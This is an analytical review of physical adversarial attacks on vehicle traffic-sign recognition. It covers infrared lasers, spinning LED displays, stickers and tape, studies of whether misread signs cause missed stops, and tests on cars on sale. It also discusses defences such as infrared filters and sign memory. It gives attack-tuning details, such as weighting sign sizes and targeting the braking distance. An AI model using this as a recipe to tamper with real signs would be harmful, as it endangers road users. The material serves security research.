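People can't see light with a wavelength much above 760 nanometres, but camera sensors respond to wavelengths up to about 1,000. Most cameras have a filter to block infrared, which distorts colours. Some car cameras are built without the filter so that they work better in the dark, and infrared light then shows up in the image as red, purple or magenta. Carmakers rarely publish such details, but Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues believe that the cameras in the Tesla Model 3 have no filter.

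In an earlier infrared attack, the attacker had to aim light straight at the camera of a moving car. Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues instead reflected an infrared laser off a traffic sign, so the attacker only had to hit a stationary target. A laser beam stays narrow over long distances, which keeps the spot bright enough to work by day and at night. The laser was up to 25 metres from the sign, and in the outdoor tests the spot covered 7% to 17% of the sign.

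The researchers tested the attack on stop signs and speed limit signs using four unfiltered cameras. Counting any wrong label as a success, the success rate was 100% indoors with nothing moving and at least 80.5% outdoors with a car travelling at up to 13 km/h. The attacker did not need the model's weights but had to query a similar model and see its confidence scores, which would be difficult with a carmaker's private software.

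*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, June 2026) replaced the laser with a spinning blade of infrared LEDs. If the camera's exposure lasts for at least one full turn, the lights merge into a bright disc or a pair of wedges. The spinning blade looks almost transparent to a person. The attacker can remotely change the shape or switch it off.

The exposure time T must satisfy T ≥ 1/f, where f is the number of turns per second. At 50 turns a second, the exposure has to last at least 20 milliseconds, which is realistic only in dim light. A daylight exposure of 1 millisecond would need 1,000 turns a second. GhostStripe needs short exposures, so it is better suited to bright light.

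Kühr and colleagues tested 12 models with a stationary camera 5 to 20 metres from the sign. For six of them, the table gives the share of frames in indoor daytime tests in which the model misread a stop sign behind a 30-centimetre disc.

| Model | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, German signs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt small, German signs | 40.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
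| VGG-16, German signs | 0% | 0.8% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt base, German signs | 0% | 0% | 0.03% | 13.3% |
| YOLO11, everyday objects | 0% | 43.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Faster R-CNN, everyday objects | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers chose the disc's position using the first two models, so the other rows show how well the attack transferred to other models. The attack transferred to most models at longer distances but to few at 5 metres. With the lights off and the blade still spinning, nearly all the models read the sign correctly, so the blade itself did not cause the errors. The most common wrong label was "no vehicles"; the German sign for this is an empty white disc with a red border. Some models may have mistaken the bright disc on a red sign for that sign.

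At night, with car headlamps on the signs, the full disc caused errors in at least 73% of frames for the two models tested. In the moving test, the researchers drove towards a 30 km/h speed limit sign in an indoor car park, at no more than 10 km/h and with a smaller disc. Over five runs, the share of misread frames ranged from 23% to 98% across seven models, and stayed at or above 58% for five of them. The researchers did not test a commercial vehicle's own camera or software.

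### How light compares with stickers

Most of the light attacks need working equipment near the sign when the car passes, whereas stickers need no power or attention once in place. The equipment makes these attacks less convenient but gives the attacker more control.

| Attack | What has to line up | Suitable light | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker | Sticker and sign | Day or night, weaker in glare | The sticker |
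| Projected pattern | Projector and sign | Dusk, dark cloud or night | Nothing on the sign |
| Shadow | Light source, object and sign | Strong direct light | Nothing on the sign |
| GhostStripe | Lamp, sign, camera timing and car position | Daylight without direct sun | Nothing on the sign |
| Infrared laser | Laser and sign | Day or night | Nothing on the sign |
| Infrared spinning display | Display and sign | Dim light or night | The display, until someone removes it |

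Nassi and colleagues consider the lack of evidence a major advantage of phantoms, particularly if the attacker hacks a billboard and never visits the road. But a car that saves its camera footage would have a record of the phantom, and an unfiltered camera would also record infrared light. Light attacks and stickers are also less distinct than they appear in the table. *WIP: Adversarial Retroreflective Patches* (2024) describes a patch that works best at night because its material sends light back towards the source. The patch has the simplicity of a sticker and gives the attacker some of the control over timing that light does.

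### What an infrared filter costs

A camera filter that blocks infrared light is the direct remedy for infrared attacks. Kühr and colleagues tested the same sensor with and without one. Two models misread every image of the attacked sign without the filter, but with it the spinning display disappeared from the image and both models read every sign correctly, with an average confidence of about 93%. The filter should also stop the laser attack, whichever vision model the car uses, because it keeps the infrared light from reaching the sensor. It does not protect against visible light. Kühr and colleagues also built a version of the display with coloured lights, and its blue, cyan and magenta discs caused errors in every frame from 5 to 20 metres.

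The filter also removes infrared light that helps the camera see in the dark. Kühr and colleagues warn that this can make the image worse or the car's perception less reliable at night, but they did not measure the loss. It may be small for sign reading, because signs strongly reflect light from headlamps. It would matter more for a pedestrian in dark clothing, who reflects much less visible light. A car with several front cameras could therefore have a filter on the one that reads signs and leave another unfiltered for night vision. This would be easiest in a new design, since Kühr and colleagues consider it potentially impractical to add filters to cars already on the road.

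## From a misread sign to a missed stop, 2021–2026

Most of the experiments with stickers, posters and light counted the frames in which the attack worked, which can't show whether a car would have crossed a stop line without stopping.

In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) distinguish model-level failures, such as a wrong label, from system-level failures, in which the vehicle violates its safety or functional requirements, for example by running a stop line. They searched scientific databases and found 9,748 papers. After filtering by venue and relevance, they kept 21 on attacks that cause system-level failures.

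### Few tests of the whole vehicle

Shen and colleagues documented this gap in 2022. Only 25.4% of the studies in their survey tested how the vehicle behaved, and for camera object detection, the most studied component, the figure was 7.4%. In drone security every attack study tested the whole system, and in speech recognition 94% did. Cost explains some of the difference, since a suitable test vehicle costs about $250,000 and testing it requires a track and safety precautions.

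A driving simulator is cheaper, but studies that use one don't always test how the car drives. *Out-of-Bounding-Box Triggers* (2024) places a pattern under a stop sign in CARLA, a widely used simulator, but mainly measures the percentage of time the detector fails to recognise the sign. *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* also examines the car's response, and reports that altered signs delayed the simulated car's automatic braking. Whether such a delay matters depends on how much room the car had to spare.

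Shen and colleagues simulated three earlier hiding attacks: RP2 stickers, a printed sign by Chen and colleagues, and stickers by Zhao and colleagues. They tested 45 combinations of five speeds from 10 to 30 mph, three kinds of light and three kinds of weather. The printed sign went undetected in over 90% of frames within 10 metres. At 10 mph, each sticker attack hid the sign for at least 50 frames in a row.

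Neither sticker attack caused a stop-line violation. The printed sign caused violations only at 10 mph. At higher speeds, the tracker had registered the sign from farther away and was still tracking it when the car had to brake. To check the simulator, Shen and colleagues compared its detection results for the printed sign with those from 20 real drives and found an average correlation of 0.75. This result reasonably supports the simulated detections but not the simulated braking.

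### Real detection rates in a simulated car

In a 2023 study, Wang and colleagues measured how often printed signs were detected outdoors and used the results in a simulator. They made full-size stop signs for five combinations of attack and detector, and filmed each sign with a phone from the driving lane in nine distance bands, most of them 5 metres long. Each detection rate comes from at least 400 frames.

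The simulated car then drove towards a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph. In each frame, the software randomly dropped the sign's detection, with a probability equal to the detector's measured miss rate for the printed sign in that distance band. The remaining detections went to a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo system and a speed controller from OpenPilot, running in a closed loop.

Wang and colleagues report no violations for any of the five pairings in ten runs at each speed. The attacks' average success rates ranged from 5.2% to 71.2% of frames. The highest rate was for the RP2 stickers on YOLO v2, a detector that also missed most distant signs without stickers. Between 10 and 15 metres, it detected the sign slightly more often with stickers than without them, in 76.2% of frames compared with 71.3%.

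The zero for YOLO v2 is less reliable above 25 mph. A later table in the same study leaves out YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph, and YOLO v3 at 35 mph. Wang and colleagues explain that this table covers only cases in which the car always stopped for an unaltered sign. The car must therefore have failed to stop for some unaltered signs in the missing cases, yet the first table shows no violations there, with or without an attack. The results for YOLO v5 don't have this inconsistency.

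### Braking distance and the tracker's memory

A car braking at a constant rate a from speed v stops in a distance of v²/(2a). Wang and colleagues used 6 m/s² for the hardest braking and 3.4 m/s² for a gentler stop. The attacker also has to cause more missed frames than the tracker allows. The table gives the distances for a camera that takes 20 frames a second.

| Speed | Hard braking (6 m/s²) | Gentle braking (3.4 m/s²) | Distance covered in 6 frames | Distance covered in 40 frames |
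|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10 m | 18 m | 3.4 m | 22 m |
| 30 mph | 15 m | 26 m | 4.0 m | 27 m |
| 35 mph | 20 m | 36 m | 4.7 m | 31 m |

Suppose the car is travelling at 35 mph and its tracker has already registered the sign. If the tracker drops the sign after 6 missed frames, the attacker must hide it continuously for 4.7 metres of the car's approach and finish before the car is 20 metres from the line. If the tracker drops it after 40 frames, the attacker must start hiding it when the car is about 51 metres away.

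A high average success rate doesn't guarantee an unbroken run of misses. If each frame has an independent 90% chance of a miss, the chance that the detector misses every frame in a particular stretch is 53% for 6 frames but only 1.5% for 40. Raising the per-frame chance to 98% brings the 40-frame figure to only 45%. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate that an attack on the detector alone can succeed in 98% of frames and still fail to affect the tracker.

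The arithmetic also helps explain why the printed sign worked only at 10 mph in Shen and colleagues' simulation. The sign was most likely to go undetected within 10 metres of the car. At 10 mph, hard braking takes less than 2 metres, so the car spends almost two seconds between the 10-metre mark and the braking point. At 20 mph, it spends less than half a second there.

It is easier for an attacker to keep the tracker from ever registering the sign. The tracker's long memory is then no obstacle, because it has no record of the sign. But the attack must hide the sign all the way from where the detector would first recognise it to the braking point.

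The next table shows why Jia and colleagues' original attack on YOLO v5 failed at this. The last column covers Wang and colleagues' redesigned version.

| Distance | YOLO v5 detects the clean sign | With the original attack | With the redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–40 m | 25.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 30–35 m | 52.3% | 3.9% | 0% |
| 25–30 m | 89.4% | 48.4% | 0.3% |
| 20–25 m | 98.7% | 88.2% | 6.6% |
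| 15–20 m | 100% | 99.7% | 52.8% |
| 10–15 m | 100% | 100% | 95.7% |

At 35 mph, the car takes about six frames to cover each 5-metre band. With the original attack, the detector recovers between 30 and 20 metres, so a tracker that needs four detections in a row will usually register the sign by the time the car must brake. The attack's success beyond 30 metres therefore usually makes no difference to whether the car stops in time. With the redesigned attack, the detector recovers only at closer range, and four detections in a row before the 20-metre mark are almost impossible. If the tracker registers the sign at 15 metres, the car will still be doing about 18 mph at the line, even with full braking.

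### Redesigning the attack around the braking point

Wang and colleagues changed two things about how attackers simulate views of a sign. Earlier attacks picked the sign's size in the image at random, with every size in the range equally likely. As a car approaches a real sign, some sizes are more common than others, because the sign grows slowly while it is far away and quickly at the end.

If f is the focal length, L the width of the sign, v the car's speed and η the number of frames per second, the number of frames in which the sign is close to s pixels wide is proportional to

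η·f·L / (v·s²)

A sign 40 pixels wide appears in four times as many frames as one 80 pixels wide. The redesigned attack draws each size s with a probability proportional to 1/s².

Simulating all sign sizes equally often greatly underrepresents distant views. Suppose a sign appears 30 pixels wide at 40 metres and 240 pixels wide at 5 metres. A car travelling at 25 mph and recording 20 frames a second captures about 63 frames between those distances, and the sign is 30 to 60 pixels wide in 57% of them. Equal sampling would draw only 14% of the simulated views from that size range, and 57% from 10 to 5 metres away, where the car can no longer stop.

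The other change limits the sizes at which the sign appears to those seen between the minimum braking distance and the distance at which the detector begins to recognise an unaltered sign. The search then skips views that cannot affect the stop, and the narrower range makes it easier to find a single pattern that works across it.

The table shows the share of ten runs in which the car crossed the stop line. It includes versions with only one of the two changes.

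| Detector and speed | Original attack | Sizes weighted by 1/s² | Limited range | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| YOLO v3, 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| YOLO v3, 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| YOLO v5, 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| YOLO v5, 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| YOLO v5, 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

With both changes, the average violation rate rose from zero to about 70%. The success rate over all frames rose much less, from 41.0% to 62.3% for YOLO v5, for example. It more than doubled in the range that matters for braking, from 26.6% to 57.4%. An attacker or tester who looked only at the overall success rate would have missed most of the improvement.

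Faster cars were easier to attack because they have to decide to brake while the sign is still small in the image. At 25 mph, the car can delay that decision until it is 10 metres from the sign. The redesigned attack on YOLO v5 hid the sign in only 4.3% of frames between 10 and 15 metres and caused no violations at that speed. The 10% in the table was achieved only after adding a penalty that made the pattern smoother.

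Wang and colleagues also varied the tracker and the braking rate for YOLO v5 at 35 mph. The redesigned attack caused violations in 98% of runs on average, and succeeded even against the tracker that waits for 40 missed frames. With gentle braking, the original attack also caused violations, in 20% of runs with one tracker and 50% with another. The finding that earlier attacks had no effect on driving therefore depends on the car braking hard.

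These gentle-braking results are hard to interpret. At 3.4 m/s² the car needs 36 metres to stop, but YOLO v5 rarely detected even an unaltered sign from that far away. Wang and colleagues give no violation rate for an unaltered sign in this setting, so some of the violations may not have been caused by the attack.

The researchers also tested a printed T-shirt pattern that hides a pedestrian from the detector. The original attack caused collisions in about 47% of simulated runs, and the redesigned one in about 82%. So the lack of an effect on the vehicle was specific to the stop-sign attacks. However, a real car would often have lidar or radar to detect a person.

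### What the simulation leaves out

The most questionable simplification is treating detection as random and independent from frame to frame. In a real video, neighbouring frames look alike, so a detector tends to miss or detect a sign for several frames in a row. Long runs of misses help an attacker outlast a tracker, but long runs of detections help the tracker register the sign. The net effect could favour either side, and the average rates for each band aren't enough to predict it.

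The study also treats detections inside the braking distance as unimportant. That is right if the tracker first registers the sign too late for the car to stop. But with a planner that makes a new decision every frame, a car that has begun to brake might release the brakes when the tracker loses the sign at 12 metres. Attacks that work best at close range could then be more dangerous than the study assumes.

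Other omissions made the simulated car easier to fool. It had no stored map of stop signs, no lidar, and no lasting memory of signs it had detected. Wang and colleagues found in 2024 that such memory is common in cars on sale. The attackers also knew the detector's inner workings. The 2023 study is strong evidence that the distance at which an attack works matters more than its average success, but the study's 70% figure is not an estimate of how often a real car would run a stop sign. Wang and colleagues themselves say the effect on real driving systems remains unclear.

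### Later tests in simulation and on small vehicles

In *AdROD*, a study of defences, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a different simulated car. This car stops if it detects the sign in at least three frames within a short time, two of them consecutive. Without an attack, it stopped safely at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h. With a redesigned patch on the sign and no defence, it missed more stops as its speed rose. At 40 km/h (25 mph), it missed more than half of its stops even after the researchers had shifted the patch's brightness 60% of the way towards that of its surroundings, and over 10% even after they had matched it fully.

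Their outdoor test was less alarming. They printed a patch, attached it to a stop sign on a private road and approached it from 20 metres. The patch had no effect until they were within 12 metres, because the camera could not capture enough of its detail from farther away. The detector missed the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres and in all frames between 8 and 4 metres.

A car at 40 km/h needs about 10 metres to stop under hard braking. Between 20 and 12 metres from the sign, a 20-frame-a-second camera would record about 14 clear views of it, more than enough to trigger the stop. The simulated violations may therefore be partly due to how the simulator renders a distant patch. The outdoor attack could still matter for a faster car or a weaker camera, but neither result can substitute for the other.

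An attacker can also make the car react too late. *SlowPerception* (2024) describes an attack that delays the perception software and reports that it caused collisions or stop-sign violations with 97% average effectiveness in simulation. The stop-sign tests used speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph, and two earlier delay attacks had no such effect. At 35 mph, the car travels almost 16 metres during a one-second delay, so it can detect the sign correctly and still cross the stop line.

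Tests on physical vehicles are scarce. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) used two small research vehicles, a JetRacer and a Yahboom X3, but published measurements only from the Yahboom. It used a single camera to follow a track without traffic signs at 1 to 2 metres a second. A neural network picked a target point on the road ahead, and a controller steered towards it.

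Nguyen and colleagues made ten runs per attack, each with 5 seconds of normal driving and 8 seconds of attack. Only one attack was physical, and it used a projector to cast false lane lines on the track. The others altered images, steering commands or timing inside the vehicle's software, on the assumption that the attacker had already broken into it.

The projected false lines changed the steering by an average of 0.27 on the software's own scale, compared with 0.72 when the attacker overwrote the steering commands directly. The lines hardly changed processing time or frame rate, so a monitor that checks for unusual computing load would not detect them. It could easily detect the digital attack that cut the frame rate by 68.5%.

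Nguyen and colleagues measured each steering value against the average for an unattacked run, so their steering figure would also count a normal bend in the track as a deviation. In the tests, a projected image did change the steering of a moving vehicle in a closed loop. But the vehicle moved at walking pace, had no tracker for signs and didn't have to make a stop, so the tests don't establish how much a misread sign affects a full-size car.

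### Missed stops, false stops and wrong speed limits

The simulations mostly measure missed stops, but Wang and colleagues also list unexpected emergency braking and speeding as possible hazards. The planner responds differently in each case, and the remaining safeguards also differ.

If the planner receives no stop sign detection, the car will continue past the stop line at the speed of the road. A sticker that makes the car read the sign as "speed limit 45" could be worse, because the car may also speed up. A map that records the sign would prevent the error if the planner gives the map priority over the camera. Otherwise, the car depends on detecting crossing traffic, which lidar and radar help it do.

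That protection works only if the crossing car comes into view early enough. At 35 mph the self-driving car needs 20 metres to stop, plus the distance it covers while the software reacts. Stop signs often stand at junctions where a building or hedge blocks the view, so the other car may appear too late. Its driver might brake, but will probably expect the car with the stop sign to wait. On an empty road, a missed stop would be a traffic offence but wouldn't cause a crash, and the violation rates above don't distinguish missed stops that would end in a crash from those that wouldn't.

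A false sign has to be detected in only a few frames for the tracker to register it. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* reports a simulation in which the car stopped for the paper's new false sign in every trial. It never stopped for earlier designs when the comparison was limited to patterns that people did not mistake for a stop sign.

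The main danger is being hit from behind, and it depends on how hard the car brakes. Suppose two cars are travelling at 35 mph and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes at 6 m/s². To avoid a collision, that driver needs a gap of about 23 metres if the front car also brakes at 6 m/s², but only about 9 metres if it brakes at 3.4 m/s².

A false sign that the detector picks up only at close range could be more dangerous than one it sees from far away. In Jia and colleagues' daytime tests, false signs nearly always failed to fool the detector beyond 25 metres. To stop within 25 metres from 35 mph, a car has to brake at almost 5 m/s², and the driver behind needs a gap of about 19 metres to avoid hitting it.

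Lidar offers little help against a printed false sign because it would detect a real, solid board. A map could show no junction at that spot, and a planner could treat a stop sign in the middle of a motorway as suspect. If the car still stops, a supervising driver can press the accelerator, and automatic emergency braking in the car behind may prevent a collision. A driverless car with nobody inside to override it may stay where it is and block the road, which Shen and colleagues class as a loss of mobility.

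The planner treats a speed limit as an upper bound on its target speed. If the car reads a 25 mph sign as 45, it may accelerate, but it should still keep its distance from the car in front, slow down for bends and brake for people. At the higher speed, it would have less time to react to other road users. A stored limit for the road would contradict the misread sign, but the car has good reason to use the camera's reading because a temporary limit can differ from the stored one.

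The loss of time can be serious. A car braking hard needs 10 metres to stop from 25 mph and 34 metres from 45 mph. If a child steps out and the car starts to brake 20 metres away, it will stop in time from 25 mph, but from 45 mph it will still be doing about 29 mph when it reaches the child. Wang and colleagues chose the 25 mph sign for their tests on cars partly because it usually marks residential or school areas.

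A false low limit is less dangerous in itself. If the car reads 65 mph as 25 on a motorway, gradual slowing gives the traffic behind time to respond, while sudden braking creates much the same risk as a false stop. A planner can reduce that risk by capping how quickly the car slows for a new speed limit, since taking a few seconds longer to reach a lower limit rarely endangers anyone. It can't delay as long for a stop sign, because the car may be too close to stop by the time it has confirmed the sign.

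## Tests on cars on sale, 2019–2025

The simulated cars of 2022 and 2023 ran public software that researchers could read and change. An attack on a car on sale has to transfer from another model, and researchers can test it only by driving the car past the printed pattern.

### Tests on one or two cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) describes an early test of this kind. The team, from Harman International's automotive security unit, chose speed limit signs because most systems on sale could recognise only those. They designed their patterns on two classifiers they had trained on German speed limit signs, averaging over random views as in expectation over transformation. They used only shades of grey so that the changes might pass for wear or sun damage.

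The group expected fewer than 5% of its designs to fool the car, so it screened them before printing. It showed about 1,500 designs on a television, photographed them from 7 to 15 metres away, and ran a third classifier on the photographs. About 100 designs fooled this classifier in more than 90% of the views in which it classified the unaltered sign correctly. The group picked the final set from these by hand.

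The researchers then drove a car past the printed signs on a test track in the Negev desert, at 30 to 70 km/h, and recorded the output of the car's sign-recognition system. About 40% of the signs fooled the system, and those did so on almost every lap. Some made it output the false limit the researchers had chosen. Others made it freeze for about a minute, which the researchers had not expected and could not explain.

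The 40% success rate is hard to compare with others. It counts freezes as successes but not signs that produced no reaction, which a study of hiding attacks would count. It also covers only designs that passed a strict selection, so it shows what a patient attacker can achieve but not how often a typical design transfers.

A year later, the security company McAfee used stickers to make two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, misread a 35 mph sign as 85. Both cars read signs with the EyeQ3, a camera system from the supplier Mobileye. According to McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the company's researchers first designed the stickers to fool their own classifier, then tried them on the cars. They removed the stickers one by one to find out when the error would stop, but it persisted with a single short strip of black tape, which made the 3 look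 more like an 8.

On these cars, the driver could double-tap the cruise control lever to set the car's speed to the limit that the camera had read. When the McAfee driver did so after the camera had misread the sign, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it got there. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reports that both cars sped up by the full 50 mph, which doesn't match McAfee's own account. The tape did not make the car speed up without the double tap, and this seemed to work only with the first version of the feature.

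McAfee informed Tesla and Mobileye in the autumn of 2019. Both were grateful for the research, but neither announced plans to fix the existing system. Tesla said it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware, according to MIT Technology Review, and did not answer reporters' questions. Mobileye replied that the altered sign could fool a human driver too, and that the camera was designed to assist drivers, not to support autonomous driving (Beene, 2020, *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*). It added that autonomous cars would also use other data, such as maps.

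If people also read the altered sign as 85, it isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense. McAfee says many people who saw the sign didn't realise anyone had altered it, but neither company published a test of what drivers read. Mobileye's other argument is weaker for these cars, because the camera's reading could set their speed. The driver was still responsible for noticing the error, and a jump from 35 to 85 mph is easier to notice than one from 35 to 45.

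McAfee also tried the tape on a 2020 car with Mobileye's newest camera at the time. It had no effect, though McAfee called this testing "very limited". Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016, and its newest cars in early 2020 did not appear to read speed limit signs at all. Owners of the older cars could not upgrade to the newer hardware.

Jia and colleagues tested two of their YOLO v5 attacks on an unnamed 2021 car, using a 40 km/h sign. The car could recognise only speed limits, and displayed a new one only after passing the sign. It displayed 40 when the sign was unaltered, but not when the sign carried a pattern meant to hide it or one meant to cause any wrong label. The results suggest that a pattern designed on a public detector can transfer to a car on sale, but the group tried each attack only once, so an ordinary recognition failure could explain either result.

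### Four cars and thirty combinations

Wang and colleagues, who had surveyed the best-selling US brands for sign recognition, presented a much larger test at a security conference in February 2025. To find out whether any published hiding attack works on cars in general, they chose the three that had already transferred between detectors in physical tests: the RP2 stickers that Eykholt and colleagues adapted for detectors, Zhao and colleagues' stickers, and Jia and colleagues' hiding pattern.

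None of the three groups had published its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks from the papers and consulted the original researchers. On the detectors used in the original studies, the rebuilt attacks hid the sign in 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of frames. The first and third rates are close to the originals, and the second, for Zhao and colleagues' stickers, is well above the original. Poor reproduction is therefore unlikely to explain the results on cars.

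The researchers borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They list five candidates (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but, to protect the manufacturers, don't say which one they left out or which car gave which result. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both, which made five functions to attack. With three attacks, each designed once on YOLO v5 and once on Faster R-CNN, there were 30 combinations.

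The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. In each run, the car started about 50 metres from the sign, beyond its normal detection range, and approached at 5 mph. An attack failed if the car displayed a stop sign before passing it, or a 25 mph limit as it passed the sign. The cars displayed the unaltered signs correctly in all 15 runs.

The table gives the number of runs in which the attack succeeded.

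| Attack | Designed on | Car 1, stop sign | Car 2, stop sign | Cars 2, 3 and 4, speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| Eykholt and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| Zhao and colleagues | YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| Jia and colleagues | YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
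| Jia and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |

Two of the 30 combinations worked every time, both on car 2's stop-sign function, and the other 28 never worked, so 6.67% of all runs succeeded. In the original papers, the same attacks transferred to other detectors with an average success rate of 51.6%.

The 51.6% is the share of frames in which a detector missed the sign, while the 6.67% is the share of whole approaches in which the car never displayed it in time. An attack that hides a sign in half the frames would usually not stop a car from displaying it in time, even if the attack transferred perfectly. The attacks also ranked differently on the cars than in the original papers. Jia and colleagues' pattern had the highest transfer rate in those papers, at 89.8%, but fooled none of the four cars, while the RP2 stickers had the lowest, at 18.9%, and fooled one.

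Three runs per combination are too few to rule out a moderate success rate, because an attack that works one time in five has a 51% chance of failing all three. But all 84 runs of the 28 unsuccessful combinations failed, which would be almost impossible if those combinations typically worked one time in five. Most of them must therefore have had very low success rates under these conditions.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This looks too high, because they added up the sales of all five candidate brands, including the one they didn't test, and assumed that one model represents everything its brand sells. If the untested brand was Toyota, the other four account for only about 19%.

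### Cars that remember a sign for a minute

To find out why the attacks did so badly, the researchers tested how long each car keeps a sign in memory. They parked the car, displayed an ordinary sign at the roadside for one or three seconds, and removed it. After waiting 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past where the sign had been.

Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after it was gone. Car 2 displayed the stop sign until the car had passed the spot where the sign had been, and cars 2, 3 and 4 displayed the speed limit when they reached the spot where that sign had been. This happened in every run, even when the car had detected the sign for one second and then waited a minute. Car 1 never kept the stop sign in memory.

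Wang and colleagues call this design spatial memorization. A tracker usually drops an object within three seconds of last detecting it, but these cars store a sign's type and position and clear the record only after passing that position. This makes sense for a speed limit, which applies from the sign onwards, and for a stop sign that a passing truck hides for a few seconds.

Such a memory makes hiding attacks harder. If the car detects the sign for a second at 30 metres, it keeps the sign in memory even if the pattern hides it completely once the car is within 25 metres. The memory also makes appearing attacks easier, because the car keeps a false sign that it detected for only a moment.

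With spatial memorization, an attack's success rate per frame can differ greatly from its success rate over whole approaches. Suppose an attack never works in the first half of the approach and always works in the second half. It succeeds in 50% of frames, whether it hides a real sign or creates a false one. Over the whole approach, however, the hiding attack always fails because the car memorizes the real sign in the first half, while the appearing attack always succeeds because the car memorizes the false sign in the second half.

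### From frames to whole approaches

Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into two formulas. Let d be the distance over which the car can detect the sign, v its speed, and t the shortest time it needs to memorize a sign. The approach then divides into

m = d / (v·t)

chances to memorize the sign. If the attack succeeds at each chance with probability x, independently of the others, a hiding attack has to succeed at all m of them:

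hiding success = x · x · … · x = xᵐ

An appearing attack fails only if it fails at every chance. The probability of failing once is 1 − x, so the probability of failing m times is (1 − x)ᵐ, and

appearing success = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

Suppose an attack has an 80% chance of working on each of five independent tries during an approach (x = 0.8, m = 5). A hiding attack must work all five times, so it succeeds in 0.8⁵ = 33% of approaches. An appearing attack needs to work only once, so it succeeds in 1 − 0.2⁵ = 99.97% of them.

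| Success at each chance | Hiding, 2 chances | Appearing, 2 chances | Hiding, 5 chances | Appearing, 5 chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 36% | 0.03% | 67% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% | 3% | 97% |
| 80% | 64% | 96% | 33% | 99.97% |
| 95% | 90% | 99.8% | 77% | over 99.99% |

If hiding and appearing attacks have the same success rate x at each of m chances to memorize the sign, and there is at least one chance, then hiding succeeds overall at a rate of xᵐ, which is at most x, and appearing succeeds at a rate of 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ, which is at least x. Hiding is therefore never easier than appearing under these conditions.

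In practice x changes with distance, so the researchers measured the success rate in six 5-metre bands over the last 30 metres before the sign and multiplied the rates together with a suitable exponent. They averaged the result over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and over memorization times from 0.05 to 1 second. The next table compares this average with the plain share of frames for printed stop signs.

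| Hiding attack | Frames hidden, detector known | Approaches hidden, by the formula | Frames hidden, other detectors | Approaches hidden, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

An attack can fail because it hides the sign poorly over a single range of distances. Jia and colleagues' pattern hid the sign in 88.9% of frames within 5 metres but in only 3.1% between 15 and 20 metres, where the car would almost certainly have memorized it.

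By the formula, Zhao and colleagues' false signs succeed in 87.6% of approaches on the detector they were designed for and 64.2% on others. Their hiding attack had looked stronger than their appearing attack when success was counted by frame. Their method of nesting one pattern inside another also helps much less when success is counted by approach. When Wang and colleagues applied it to an RP2 poster, the share of frames with a false detection rose by about 22 percentage points, but success over a whole approach rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

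### Are the chances independent?

The formulas assume that each chance is independent of the one before, which is unlikely because neighbouring views look alike. The same problem applies to the frames in the 2023 simulation.

If the chances are completely linked, the pattern works either for the whole approach or not at all. With x = 0.8, hiding and appearing attacks would then both succeed in 80% of approaches, however many chances the car has. In real approaches the chances are probably partly linked, which would put the success rate between 33% and 80% for hiding and between 80% and 99.97% for appearing. The memory still favours appearing attacks, but perhaps by much less than the formulas suggest.

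The results from the cars support this objection. All 30 combinations either succeeded in all three runs or failed in all three. If chance had decided each run separately, some combinations should have succeeded only once or twice. Whether an attack worked seems to have depended mostly on the pattern and the car.

The success rate also depends heavily on t, the time a car takes to memorize a sign, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. One second was the shortest time that Wang and colleagues tried, and it was always long enough for the car to memorize the sign. At 30 mph, the RP2 stickers would succeed in about 15% of approaches if memorizing takes one second, and practically never if it takes a single frame. The reported 6.6% is the average success rate over values of t from one frame to one second.

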